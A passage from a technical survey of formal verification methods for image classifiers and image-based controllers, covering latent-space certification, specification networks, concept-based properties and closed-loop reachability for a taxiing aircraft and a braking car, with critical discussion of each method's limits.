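Wong and Kolter do not bound the layers of the generator at all. They use randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier with a vote. The procedure draws many random latent values around the centre, generates a picture from each and takes the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$ and the noise has spread $\sigma$, then no shift of the latent values shorter than

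$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The probability $p$ has to be estimated, and Wong and Kolter used 10,000 draws per image and a confidence of 99.9%. Even when all 10,000 draws agree, one can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ.

With the most noise they tried, they certified correct labels for 39.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 3.9, which covers half of the encoded corruptions, and for none at a radius of 10.2, which covers three quarters. They also learned a set of lighting changes from about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. For a network that names the material at each pixel, they certified 12.4% of pixels at the radius that covers half the lighting changes. This task was hard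 even without certification, since the same network was right on only 30.7% of pixels under ordinary lighting changes.

Unlike any verifier in the previous section, the method works with any generator and classifier that a computer can run. But its certificate concerns votes around shifted latent values of the original photograph. A camera delivers only the altered picture, and a vote around that picture applies the generator a second time. The two procedures agree for pixel noise, because adding noise twice amounts to one larger addition. They may not agree for a learned generator, since adding fog to a foggy picture may not equal any single change to the clear one. The certificate therefore doesn't transfer directly to a classifier in use.

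"Probabilistic" thus has several meanings in this literature:

| Method | What it certifies | Chance that the certificate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxLine, deterministic | The answer is the same on the whole segment | None |
| ApproxLine, probabilistic | Bounds on the share of the segment with the same answer | None |
| Random sampling | Bounds on the same share | Chosen in advance, for example 0.01% |
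| Randomized smoothing | The vote is the same throughout a latent ball | 0.1% per image in Wong and Kolter's tests |

The entries "none" assume a correct program and ignore rounding.

Yuan and colleagues consider a certificate that might be wrong less desirable for uses such as driving. If each image's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. This objection seems minor, because taking more samples can make that chance as small as needed. More samples don't reduce the risk that the generator draws snow badly, but deterministic proofs have that risk too.

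### Deterministic proofs over a region

Wu and colleagues adopt Wong and Kolter's learned sets but verify classifiers against them deterministically. Their generators have eight latent variables and end in one sigmoid per pixel value, the case for which they developed the refinement method described earlier. The digit classifier in their main test has fewer than 200 hidden units. For each kind of change, they used the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The table gives the number of images certified at three values of the latent radius $\delta$.

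| Dataset and change | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Digits, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits, size | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Changes that move strokes around are much harder to certify than changes in brightness or contrast. Part of the difference may be due to the verifier rather than the classifier, because an image also counts as uncertified when the verifier times out.

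Refinement modestly increased the certified radius. For one pair of digit networks and a learned shear, the average radius was 0.104 with linear bounds alone, 0.139 with case splits on the ReLUs and 0.157 with refined sigmoids. For fog on CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287.

These radii are tiny compared with the range of changes the generator has learned. If $\delta$ limits each of the eight latent variables separately, a radius of 0.5 includes about one in 2,000 random draws from the generator's own distribution. If it limits their combined length, the radius includes about one in 100,000. Wu and colleagues cite Wong and Kolter's theorem as evidence that the learned sets capture real changes. In eight dimensions, however, a ball that holds 90% of the draws has a radius of about 3.7, and the theorem's radius is larger than that unless training is perfect. The theorem therefore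 provides little evidence about sets with a radius of 0.5 or less.

The set is centred on the image the decoder produces from the average latent value, and this image need not be the original photograph. All the sheared digits in the training data had a shear strength of at least 0.2, so the centre is presumably a sheared digit, and a small enough set around it might not contain the upright one.

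Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on the learned shear. A classifier trained on the generator's own images labelled 96.5% of sheared test digits correctly, and the verifier certified 86.6% of a sample at $\delta=0.1$. Two other methods had similar accuracy, 78.7% and 79.5%, but the verifier certified 37.0% for the first and 73.8% for the second. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. This is plausible, although at $\delta=0.05$ the verifier certified about 91% for both methods, and it may have failed to certify some images on which the classifiers were robust. The most accurate classifier also had an advantage, because the same generator supplied its training images and its test.

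A program produced all the altered images, although the title of Wu and colleagues' paper refers to "real-world" shifts. Rotation, brightness and contrast have exact formulas, so the methods in an earlier section can give results for them in degrees or brightness levels instead of units of $\delta$. The experiments show that one procedure can handle all these changes, and it would also work on photographs of real fog. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such photographs may be expensive and that the conditions of Wong and Kolter's theorem may not hold in practice. They suggest that people also check the learned changes, much as verification teams in industry keep revising their specifications with product teams.

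Later work has overcome some of these limits. GenProve required piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations, and Wu and colleagues removed that restriction in 2022. They attributed the small size of their classifiers to the limits of the verifiers of the time, and the best tools in the 2026 competition handled far larger networks joined to generators.

### Starting the proof from an encoding

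The deterministic methods described so far all push a set of latent values through the decoder, which may be larger than the classifier. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) aim to avoid most of this computation in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (LVM stands for "latent variable model"). They add an invertible encoding head to the classifier, a network that turns an image into latent values and can also run backwards, so the verifier can work with a set of latent values without passing it through a separate decoder. They report that the computation required depends relatively little on the number of pixels, and they apply the method to changes such as pose, viewpoint and partial occlusion.

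The theorem then concerns a classifier that includes the head, so someone with an existing classifier has to modify it first. Invertibility also ensures only that each encoding corresponds to exactly one image, not that the image looks like anything a camera would record.

### Keeping the line on the intended change

Yuan and colleagues return to line segments, but object to how GenProve chooses them. With GenProve, verifying a change in a dog's posture would require pictures of the same dog standing and lying down. The pictures along the line might also fall outside the intended range of change. For example, a line from a digit to the same digit turned by 30° might pass through one turned by 90°. Their system, GCERT, therefore looks for a direction at a single latent point and retrains the generator so that pictures change gradually along it.

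The Jacobian matrix $J$ measures how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in each latent variable. GCERT separates the main structure of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ from noise and decomposes that structure into the perpendicular directions described earlier. For face images of 256 × 256 pixels, about 35 of these directions noticeably change the picture. The rest leave it almost unchanged, which makes local edits possible. To open the eyes in a face image, GCERT takes a direction that alters the eye region and keeps only the part that leaves the other pixels unchanged.

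Modeling changes in weather requires a different generator, which learns from two separate sets of images, such as photographs taken on sunny days and on rainy days. No scene has to appear in both sets, so the data are much easier to collect than Wong and Kolter's pairs. An extra input controls how strongly the generator applies the rain.

The continuity condition requires a constant $C$ such that, for all latent points $z$ and $z'$,

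$$\frac1C\,\|z-z'\|\;\le\; d\big(G(z),G(z')\big)\;\le\; C\,\|z-z'\|,$$

where $d$ measures the difference in meaning between two images. The right-hand side rules out sudden jumps. The left-hand side rules out two latent points that give the same image. To encourage this, Yuan and colleagues add a training term that is meant to keep each intermediate picture close to a weighted mix of the two end pictures. (The printed formula has a minus sign where a plus seems to be intended.) For a turning head, such a mix is the double exposure again, so the ordinary training objective has to counteract the new term. They also build the generator's last layer from ReLUs instead of sigmoids, which lets a verifier follow the segment exactly. For a fixed number of layers, the cost then grows polynomially with the width of the network instead of exponentially.

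### The soundness lemma

Yuan and colleagues call a segment sound if it contains every image that the intended change can produce, and complete if it contains no other images. GCERT's lemma states that the certification is sound exactly when the verifier and the segment are both sound, and complete exactly when both are complete. The guarantee therefore also depends on showing that the segment is sound and complete, and their argument for this is weaker.

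They argue that if the segment missed an intended image, two latent points would have to produce the same picture, which continuity rules out. But the missing image may lie elsewhere in latent space, or the generator may be unable to produce it. To show completeness, they argue that an unwanted image on the segment would cause a sudden jump, but an unwanted change can also appear gradually.

A small example meets both conditions as far as anyone would normally check them, and still fails. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along a segment that is supposed to rotate a digit by 30°, and suppose the generator draws it with

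$$\text{angle}=30t\ \text{degrees},\qquad \text{extra brightness}=0.2\,\sin^2(\pi t).$$

At $t=0$, a small step changes the digit's angle but not its brightness, so the direction looks independent. This independence may not hold along the rest of the segment, because the Jacobian changes from point to point. In this example, the picture changes continuously, every point gives a different picture, and the end picture is correct, but the digit is too bright by 0.2 at the halfway point. The segment contains unwanted pictures and omits the digit turned by 15° at normal brightness.

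Yuan and colleagues also tested continuity by sampling. For translation, rotation, scaling and shearing, they compared points inside random segments with the segments' endpoints, and all 10,000 checks passed. This is good evidence for those four changes, but not proof. They could not test weather or facial expressions this way, because nobody has an independent measure of how far a mouth has opened. GCERT's guarantee therefore covers the images the generator produces along the segment, as ApproxLine's does, but there is better reason to expect these to be the intended images.

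They also report that GCERT represents geometric changes about 60% more tightly than earlier methods. This comparison somewhat favors GCERT, because its set contains the images its generator produces, whereas DeepG's looser set provably contains every rotated image.

### Labels and combinations

Every method here assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the set. Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment shows how this assumption can fail. At the full radius, a search for difficult lighting produced generated images with dark shadows that began to hide the objects, and in deep enough shadow no network could be expected to identify the material. Yuan and colleagues respond to the general concern by arguing that their generators learn only from natural images, so an eye will never turn into a nose. That keeps each image plausible, but the person's identity can still change over a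 sequence of plausible portraits.

Segments also leave out combinations of changes. Suppose GCERT proves that a face classifier is unaffected along each of 35 directions. If each change is either absent or fully present, there are $2^{35}$ combinations, or about 34 billion. The proofs cover only the original portrait and the 35 portraits with a single change, so they don't cover a portrait in which a man has both grown a moustache and turned his head. Wu and colleagues' regions include every combination of their latent variables, but only for very small changes.

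## Specifications that use other networks to define concepts

The proofs in the previous section use a generator to draw changed versions of a photograph. A specification can also use a network to recognise things. For example, it might require a car to brake whenever a second network detects a stop sign. The second network's weights replace the missing formula that would define a stop sign in terms of pixels, and a verifier can reason about them together with the perception network's weights.

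### A recogniser inside the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call the recogniser a specification network. Let $f$ turn a camera image into "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", and let $s$ answer whether the image contains a stop sign. In their language, NESAL, the braking property is

$$\{x_1=x_2\}\quad y_1\leftarrow f(x_1)\,\wedge\, y_2\leftarrow s(x_2)\quad \{y_2=\text{yes}\rightarrow y_1=\text{decelerate}\}.$$

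The first bracket requires both networks to receive the same image. The middle part runs the networks, and the last bracket gives the condition on their outputs. The verifier replaces $f$ and $s$ with the equations of their units and searches for an image on which $s$ outputs "yes" and $f$ does not decelerate. If there is none, the property holds for every image. This check needs neither a starting photograph nor a generator. Xie and colleagues built their tool on Marabou, mainly by extending it to accept several networks in one query.

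The experiments tested three kinds of property on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs. $f$ was always a small classifier, so none of the tests involved driving. Five repetitions with different networks gave 2,200 verification tasks.

| Property | Tasks per dataset | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a detector recognises class $c$, the classifier answers $c$ | 50 | Counterexamples, one timeout | All proved |
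| On familiar images, the classifier answers $c$ only with high confidence | 1,000 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| Two classifiers give nearly the same outputs | 50 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The 50 traffic-sign proofs are surprisingly strong. Each shows that the detector never answers "yes" where a separately trained classifier disagrees, for any pattern of 256 pixel values, including pure noise. The detectors have only three hidden layers of five units. If a detector never answers "yes" at all, the property is true whatever the classifier does, and a detector for one of ten equally common signs could reach 90% accuracy by always answering "no". Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution of the images explains the proofs, but they report no accuracy for the detectors. Running each detector on photographs of its own sign would show whether its proof holds only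 because it never answers "yes".

An autoencoder defines the "familiar images" in the second property. Autoencoders tend to reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the specification considers only images that the autoencoder reproduces to within a chosen error. This condition is meant to exclude noise. When Xie and colleagues dropped it for the digit classifiers, they could not find any counterexamples that looked close to a real digit. They describe the counterexamples found with the condition as much more meaningful.

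In words, they require the classifier to label familiar images *correctly* and with high confidence. But the formula doesn't include the correct label and only requires high confidence whenever the classifier answers $c$, so a classifier that confidently reads every 7 as a 1 could satisfy it.

### Recognising a bend from internal features

A recogniser that reads pixels forces the verifier to handle two complete networks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had already found a way around this by attaching the recogniser near the output of the perception network. They studied a network that Audi developed as a standby system, which turns a camera image into the next waypoint and orientation for the car. One aim was to prove that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. The method has three steps:

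1. People label training images according to whether the road bends right.
2. A small classifier, the characterizer, learns to predict these labels from the values in one of the network's last layers. It has to be right on every training image.
3. The verifier searches for values of that layer for which the characterizer answers "bends right" and the remaining layers steer far left.

The search can skip the early layers, which may contain millions of units. This is sound because the search covers every set of values that an image can produce in the chosen layer, though it also covers values that no image produces.

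Suppose the layer has two values, $a$ and $b$. The characterizer outputs "bends right" when $a\ge0.5$, and the steering output is $a-2b$, where −0.5 or less means far left. An unrestricted search finds the counterexample $a=0.5$ and $b=10$, which may be impossible for a real image. On the training images, $a$ stays between 0.2 and 0.9 and $b$ between 0 and 0.6. These ranges still allow $a=0.5$ and $b=0.6$, which give an output of −0.7. If $a$ also exceeds $b$ by at least 0.2 on every training image, and the search is limited to such values, the lowest output for a right-hand bend is −0.4, at $a=0.8$ and $b=0.6$, so the property holds. Cheng and colleagues found that ranges of single values were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring values.

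The proof holds only for images whose values stay within limits taken from the training images, so a monitor in the car has to check every frame and raise a warning when a value falls outside them. For images within the limits, Cheng and colleagues proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, and they suspect that the network itself is the reason.

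All the data came from one section of the German A9 motorway, in different lanes and weather. A monitor built from such data may give many warnings elsewhere, or miss unfamiliar scenes whose values happen to stay within the limits. In the later tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) stress that monitors need rigorous design and that data from outside the intended operating conditions are important to that design.

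The monitor also can't detect a bend that the characterizer fails to recognise. Cheng and colleagues first assume that a characterizer with no errors on the training images makes none anywhere, then relax this assumption. If $\gamma$ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the characterizer misses it, the guarantee holds with probability $1-\gamma$, provided that the network also behaves safely on the characterizer's training images. This figure can be misleading. If 2% of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses a quarter of those, $\gamma$ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%, even though the proof doesn't cover a quarter of the bends.

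The method does not work for some concepts. When Cheng and colleagues trained a characterizer to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They suggest that, before its last layers, the network discards information it doesn't need for its output. If so, the path it outputs can't depend on traffic in adjacent lanes either.

### Concepts from captions

Every characterizer needs its own labelled images. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, define concepts with captions instead. They use a vision-language model called CLIP. To measure how strongly a picture shows "metallic", they average the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" and take the cosine of the angle between this average and the picture's vector. Their specifications compare two such strengths, for example

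$$\text{predict}(\text{truck})\;\Rightarrow\;\text{wheels}>\text{ears}.$$

If the classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than the concept "ears". This property concerns the reasons for an output but not its correctness, so a classifier that labels every car as a truck could satisfy it.

Verifying CLIP's image encoder together with the classifier would take far too much computation. Mangal and colleagues avoid this with an affine map, $r(w)=Mw+d$. It turns the 512 internal features $w$ that a classifier called ResNet18 computes from an image into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same image. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the caption vectors for "wheels" and "ears", each scaled to length 1. The length of $r(w)$ affects both cosines equally and cancels out, so wheels are stronger than ears exactly when

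$$(Mw+d)\cdot(q_1-q_2)>0.$$

This condition is linear in $w$, and so is ResNet18's last step from features to class scores. The verifier therefore only has to solve linear programs, which took at most a few seconds.

The result is meaningful only if CLIP's similarities match what people see. Mangal and colleagues tested this on RIVAL10, a set of photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. For trucks, six attributes count as relevant and twelve as irrelevant, and pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons. Each comparison held for a high share of the truck photographs, except some involving the attribute "text".

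The map between the two networks also has to preserve the concepts. On test images, it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. It failed, for example, on a photograph of a plane that CLIP labels correctly but ResNet18 classifies as a ship. The vector that the map computes from ResNet18's features is also closer to "ship" than to "plane". The specification "if the classifier predicts ship, then ship > plane" is therefore true of this picture, because the classifier's prediction and the concept strengths both come from the same misleading features.

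Finally, verification requires choosing which feature vectors to check. Mangal and colleagues used boxes around the features of known images, as Cheng and colleagues did. Boxes around whole classes also contained many feature combinations that probably no photograph produces, and these led to violations. For trucks and cars, they then tried 21 smaller boxes, each around images that activate a similar pattern of units. Three satisfied every specification, but each contained only one feature vector. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness. They suggest checking the comparisons at run time, which *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) also explores.

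When the classifier is itself a vision-language model, it needs no map. In the gyoza example of Yang and colleagues, the vectors for "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza" span a plane. The method rotates the part of the picture's vector that lies in this plane by an angle $\varphi$ and leaves the rest unchanged. One label's lead over another is then

$$A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C,$$

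where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend only on the picture and the prompts. Setting this to zero for each pair of labels gives every angle at which the answer can change.

The calculation is exact for the vectors, but pictures of real triangular gyoza may lie off the path. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues also certify all vectors within a distance $\delta$ of the path, which requires the top label's lead over the other label to exceed $\delta$ times the distance between the two labels' vectors. Because all the vectors have length 1, the lead can never exceed that distance, so nothing can be certified once $\delta$ reaches 1. Their assumption also requires $\delta$ to be at least the distance between a picture's vector and that of its matching caption. If the cosine similarity of such a pair is 0.5 or less, this distance is at least 1 and the method can certify nothing. Yang and colleagues did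 not measure $\delta$, because this would require further annotation. They acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when pictures and captions lie far apart.

They compared their path with real photographs. They ordered the photographs by how well each matched a prompt, fitted a reference curve through the vectors, and measured the share of each path on which the label stays the same. For car colour, the share on their path differed from the reference by 11.3 percentage points on average. The difference was 32.8 points for a straight line between two images, which is what Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method certifies. For aircraft backgrounds, the straight line was slightly closer, at 13.0 points against 14.9. A vision-language model also ordered the photographs, so the reference is not independent evidence.

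### Classifiers that predict concepts first

A designer can also build the concepts into the perception network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes the label from these predictions alone. Earlier studies disagreed about whether such a model is more stable than an ordinary classifier. It might be, since irrelevant details can't easily pass through the bottleneck.

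Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck built on the same network in *Interpretable but Fragile?*. They produced the images with a generator whose concepts can be edited. They either added noise to the generator's latent variables (a "geometric" perturbation) or flipped some of its concepts before generating the image (a "semantic" perturbation). They tested five random subsets of 200 images, using only images on which both classifiers initially agreed. The table gives the share of labels that changed for 200 bird species, with 15 concepts.

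| Change | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| One concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |

The bottleneck was slightly less stable throughout, but only the difference at five flips was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A changed label is also not necessarily an error, because people tell bird species apart by such attributes, and flipping five of them may well produce a picture of another species. On RIVAL10, where the classes are as different as trucks and frogs, five flips changed less than 1% of labels in either classifier.

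Zhang and colleagues also used randomized smoothing to compute certificates that hold with 95% confidence. On the bird images, the certificates covered fewer than 0.01 concept flips on average, so almost no image had a guarantee against even one flip. On RIVAL10, the average was about three flips.

They suggest that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. With ten similar classes added to RIVAL10, latent noise of size 0.3 changed 8.0% of the standard ResNet-50's labels and 6.1% of the bottleneck's. But with DenseNet-161 instead of ResNet-50, the noise changed more of the bottleneck's labels (10.0%) than the standard classifier's (6.7%). Being able to name a network's concepts is therefore no reason to expect those concepts, or the labels that depend on them, to be stable.

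### When the predicate misses the hard cases

A learned predicate can be wrong, and for the stop-sign property the objection runs as follows:

1. The proof covers only images on which the recogniser $s$ answers "yes".
2. Like any trained network, $s$ misses some real stop signs, probably those that are faded, half hidden or in glare.
3. The same signs are hard for the perception network $f$, especially if both networks learned from similar pictures.
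4. The proof therefore tends to leave out the signs for which $f$ is most likely not to brake, and it may succeed only because it leaves them out.

The proof ignores any signs that $s$ misses, so its value depends on how far the two networks' mistakes overlap. Suppose that, in 10,000 photographs of stop signs, $s$ misses 300 and $f$ fails to brake for 200. If the mistakes are independent, both networks fail on about six photographs. The other 194 or so failures of $f$ are counterexamples, so the property is false and no sound verifier can prove it. If all 200 failures are among the 300 missed signs, none of these photographs rules out a proof. A successful proof therefore means that whenever $f$ makes a mistake on a real stop sign, $s$ also misses the sign.

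It also means that $f$ can't fail on a larger share of real signs than $s$ misses, which is 3% here. But someone has to measure this rate on labelled photographs, and the same photographs would give the failure rate of $f$ directly. The proof is most useful when people have tested $s$ much more thoroughly than $f$. This supports a suggestion by Xie and colleagues that regulators or certification bodies supply reference networks. A regulator could test one recogniser on a huge collection of photographs and use it to check each new version of every manufacturer's network.

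To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues sensibly advise training $s$ on different data from $f$, and preferably with a different architecture. They did not test how much this reduces the errors that the two networks share. Two separate collections of photographs can have the same gap, for instance if neither contains a sign covered in snow. Xie and colleagues also found that two classifiers always differ somewhere, but this doesn't show that they differ on realistic images, because the comparison covered every possible pixel pattern and the differences may lie in noise.

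The methods of Cheng and colleagues and Mangal and colleagues cannot follow this advice fully, because their recognisers read the perception network's own features. If glare prevents the early layers from detecting a bend, neither the steering nor the characterizer receives that information. Mangal and colleagues respond by testing each concept statistically and verifying only those that the vision-language model represents well. They also expect larger models to represent concepts better. But a model can represent a concept well on average and still misrepresent it in the rare pictures that matter most.

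Making $s$ more permissive would reduce the number of signs it misses, but it would also accept more images that contain no sign, and the verifier would find counterexamples among them. An autoencoder could filter out some of these images, but it is also a learned predicate and might reject a snow-covered sign as unlike its training data.

An engineer who trusts $s$ could also install it in the car and brake whenever either network triggers braking. The braking property would then hold for every image by construction, without a verifier, and a recogniser small enough to verify is usually small enough to run in a car. However, the car would also brake for $s$'s false alarms, and it would still drive past any sign that both networks miss.

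## Proving safety when images drive a control loop

Whether a missed stop sign or a poor distance estimate causes an accident depends on what the vehicle does next. In a closed loop, each image leads to an action, the action moves the vehicle, and the new position determines the next image. Errors can therefore build up or cancel out, and testing single images can't show which will happen.

Take an aircraft taxiing down a runway. Let $p$ be its distance from the centre line in metres and $\theta$ its heading error in degrees. A perception network estimates both from a camera image, as $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle:

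$$\phi=-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

If a network estimates the position perfectly but always reads the heading 5° too high, the aircraft settles on a path parallel to the runway and three metres to one side of the centre line. The steering angle is zero there, because $0.74p+0.44\times5=0$. If a second network's 5° error changes sign every second, the corrections nearly cancel and the aircraft wobbles by a few centimetres. Both networks have the same average error size on single images. A constant heading error of 15° would shift the path by 8.9 metres, on a runway whose edge is 10 metres from the centre line.

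### From images to reachable sets

A generator $G$ in place of the camera makes the whole loop a function of a few numbers. With $P$ for the perception network, $C$ for the steering rule, $D$ for the dynamics (the equations of motion) and $z_t$ for the latent values at step $t$, one step from state $s_t$ is

$$s_{t+1}=D\big(s_t,\;C(P(G(s_t,z_t)))\big).$$

A verifier starts from a set of states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe relative to the generator for as many steps as the calculation covers. If one does, the result is "unknown", because the sets are over-approximations and the system may never be able to reach the unsafe states in them.

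### An aircraft on a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues applied this idea to a simulated Cessna 208B in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The aircraft taxis at a constant 5 m/s and moves according to

$$p\leftarrow p+v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac vL\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time step and $L$ the distance of 5 metres between the front and back wheels. They wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway (property P1) and that the controller guides it towards the centre (property P2).

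The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, with positions up to 11 metres and headings up to 30° to either side. The perception network already worked on greyscale images of only 8 × 16 pixels, so the generator had to produce 128 brightness values. It received the position, the heading and two latent variables meant to capture what changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

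Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN, which produced good images but did not suit most verifiers of the time. To replace it, they trained two versions of a plain network with four layers of 256 ReLUs. They trained the first to fool the GAN's discriminator, but it collapsed to a narrow range of images, apparently showing only the gaps between dashes. A proof with that generator would hardly have tested the perception network on a visible dash. They trained the second to copy the GAN's images directly, with a small extra reward for fooling the discriminator. Its images matched the real ones well, so they used it for the proofs.

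They divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells, or 16,384 in total, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, the calculation has three steps:

1. A verifier bounds the smallest and largest steering angle over all positions and headings in the cell and all permitted latent values.
2. The smallest and largest values go into the equations of motion. Sine and tangent both increase over the relevant range, so this gives a rectangle that contains every possible next state.
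3. Every cell that the rectangle touches counts as a possible successor.

The result is a finite network of cells with arrows between them. To check P1, set $F(c)=1$ for each cell $c$ that extends beyond the runway's edge, and for every other cell apply

$$F(c)=\max_{c'\in\,\text{successors of }c}F(c').$$

A cell gets the value 1 if some chain of arrows from it leads off the runway, and a cell with the value 0 is safe. To check P2, one follows the arrows forwards from the starting cells until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

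Katz and colleagues proved P1 for every starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway have the aircraft near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has too little time to turn. For P2, they considered every starting position on the runway with a heading error below 10°. The reachable set shrank to a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and then stopped changing, so the aircraft cannot leave that region afterwards.

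The starting set for P2 includes some states that violate P1. An aircraft 9.9 metres from the centre and pointing 10° outwards would drift more than 30 centimetres further before turning back, even with perfect estimates. P2 guarantees that it returns, but not that it stays on the runway in the meantime.

The generator was trained on latent values from −1 to 1, but Katz and colleagues found from their first verification results that it often produced images with artefacts near the ends of this range. They therefore restricted the proof to values from −0.8 to 0.8, which excludes 36% of the generator's random draws. This is reasonable if the excluded images show nothing a camera could record, and they found that the restriction hardly reduced the generator's coverage of the training images. The proof also treats the equations of motion as exact, so it does not cover a gust of wind or a skidding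 wheel.

### Two ways to lose precision

The taxiing proof succeeds partly because the controller pulls the aircraft towards the centre strongly enough to make up for loose bounds. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) traces the looseness to two sources.

One-step error arises within a single control cycle, because the method does not track which steering angle belongs to which state. Suppose a car is between 1 and 2 metres from the centre line, and a controller with perfect vision halves that distance at every step. The correction is between 0.5 and 1 metre, and so is the true next distance. A verifier that bounds the correction separately must also allow for mismatched pairs. The largest correction at the smallest distance gives 0, and the smallest correction at the largest distance gives 1.5 metres, so the computed interval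 is three times as wide as the true one.

Composing the generator, perception network, controller and dynamics into one function removes most of this error, because the verifier can then bound the next state directly. In the example, it would find that the next distance is $p/2$ and obtain the exact interval.

Cai and colleagues first tried to add the aircraft's dynamics to the network as another layer. This failed because the verifier's early bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they included 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They switched to an exact star-set analysis, which keeps the link between each state and its steering angle. They then replaced the nonlinear dynamics with a linear formula and added a proven bound on the difference between the two.

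Multi-step error comes from the grid, because after each step the method rounds the computed set up to whole cells and starts the next step from all the states in those cells. Cai and colleagues reduce this error by unrolling the loop, which means chaining two or three control cycles into one large network and rounding only at the end. Each extra cycle makes the query harder because it adds another copy of the networks and another set of latent variables. The method also has to compute the intermediate steps separately, because a vehicle could enter an unsafe state between two roundings.

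From one taxiing cell, the original method found 55 reachable cells after two steps. Composition reduced this to 40, and two-step unrolling to 25. In the long run, the differences were larger:

| Method | Cells in the final reachable set | Time until the set stops changing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 661 | 22 s |
| Composition | 383 | 22 s |
| Composition and two-step unrolling | 240 | 26 s |

The original method's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's, so the improvements shrank the set by 64%. Cai and colleagues' conclusion calls this a reduction "by 175%", which is impossible. They do not explain why the original method took 22 seconds to converge in their run when Katz and colleagues reported 16.

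All three methods prove P2 here, so the extra precision changes only the size of the final region. But with cells twice as wide in both directions, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, both improved methods succeeded and the original failed. The two-step computation took 3,955 machine-hours for the whole grid, compared with 51 for the one-step computation.

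### Braking for a stopped car

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car has to stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance $d$ to the vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed $v$, up to 30 m/s. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and a second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command. The grid has 100 × 100 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s.

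For the greyscale version with a 20 Hz controller, simulations found collisions from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Three-step unrolling proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. One-step composition proved no cells safe, not even those where the car is almost stationary and 60 metres away.

Rounding explains this failure. A car in the furthest and slowest cell travels at up to 0.3 m/s, so it moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds. But if it starts at the near edge of its cell, it enters the next one. The method then assumes that the car could be anywhere in that cell, including at its near edge, and could again be travelling at 0.3 m/s. After about a hundred steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the real car would have stopped almost immediately. Two steps without rounding presumably give the car time to stop with light braking, so the two-step method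 proves this cell safe.

A slower controller reduces the problem, because the car moves further between roundings. The table gives the results for all the controllers.

| Controller | Rate | Collision found | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, convolutional | 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, convolutional | 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
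| Greyscale, convolutional | 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Colour, with attention | 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

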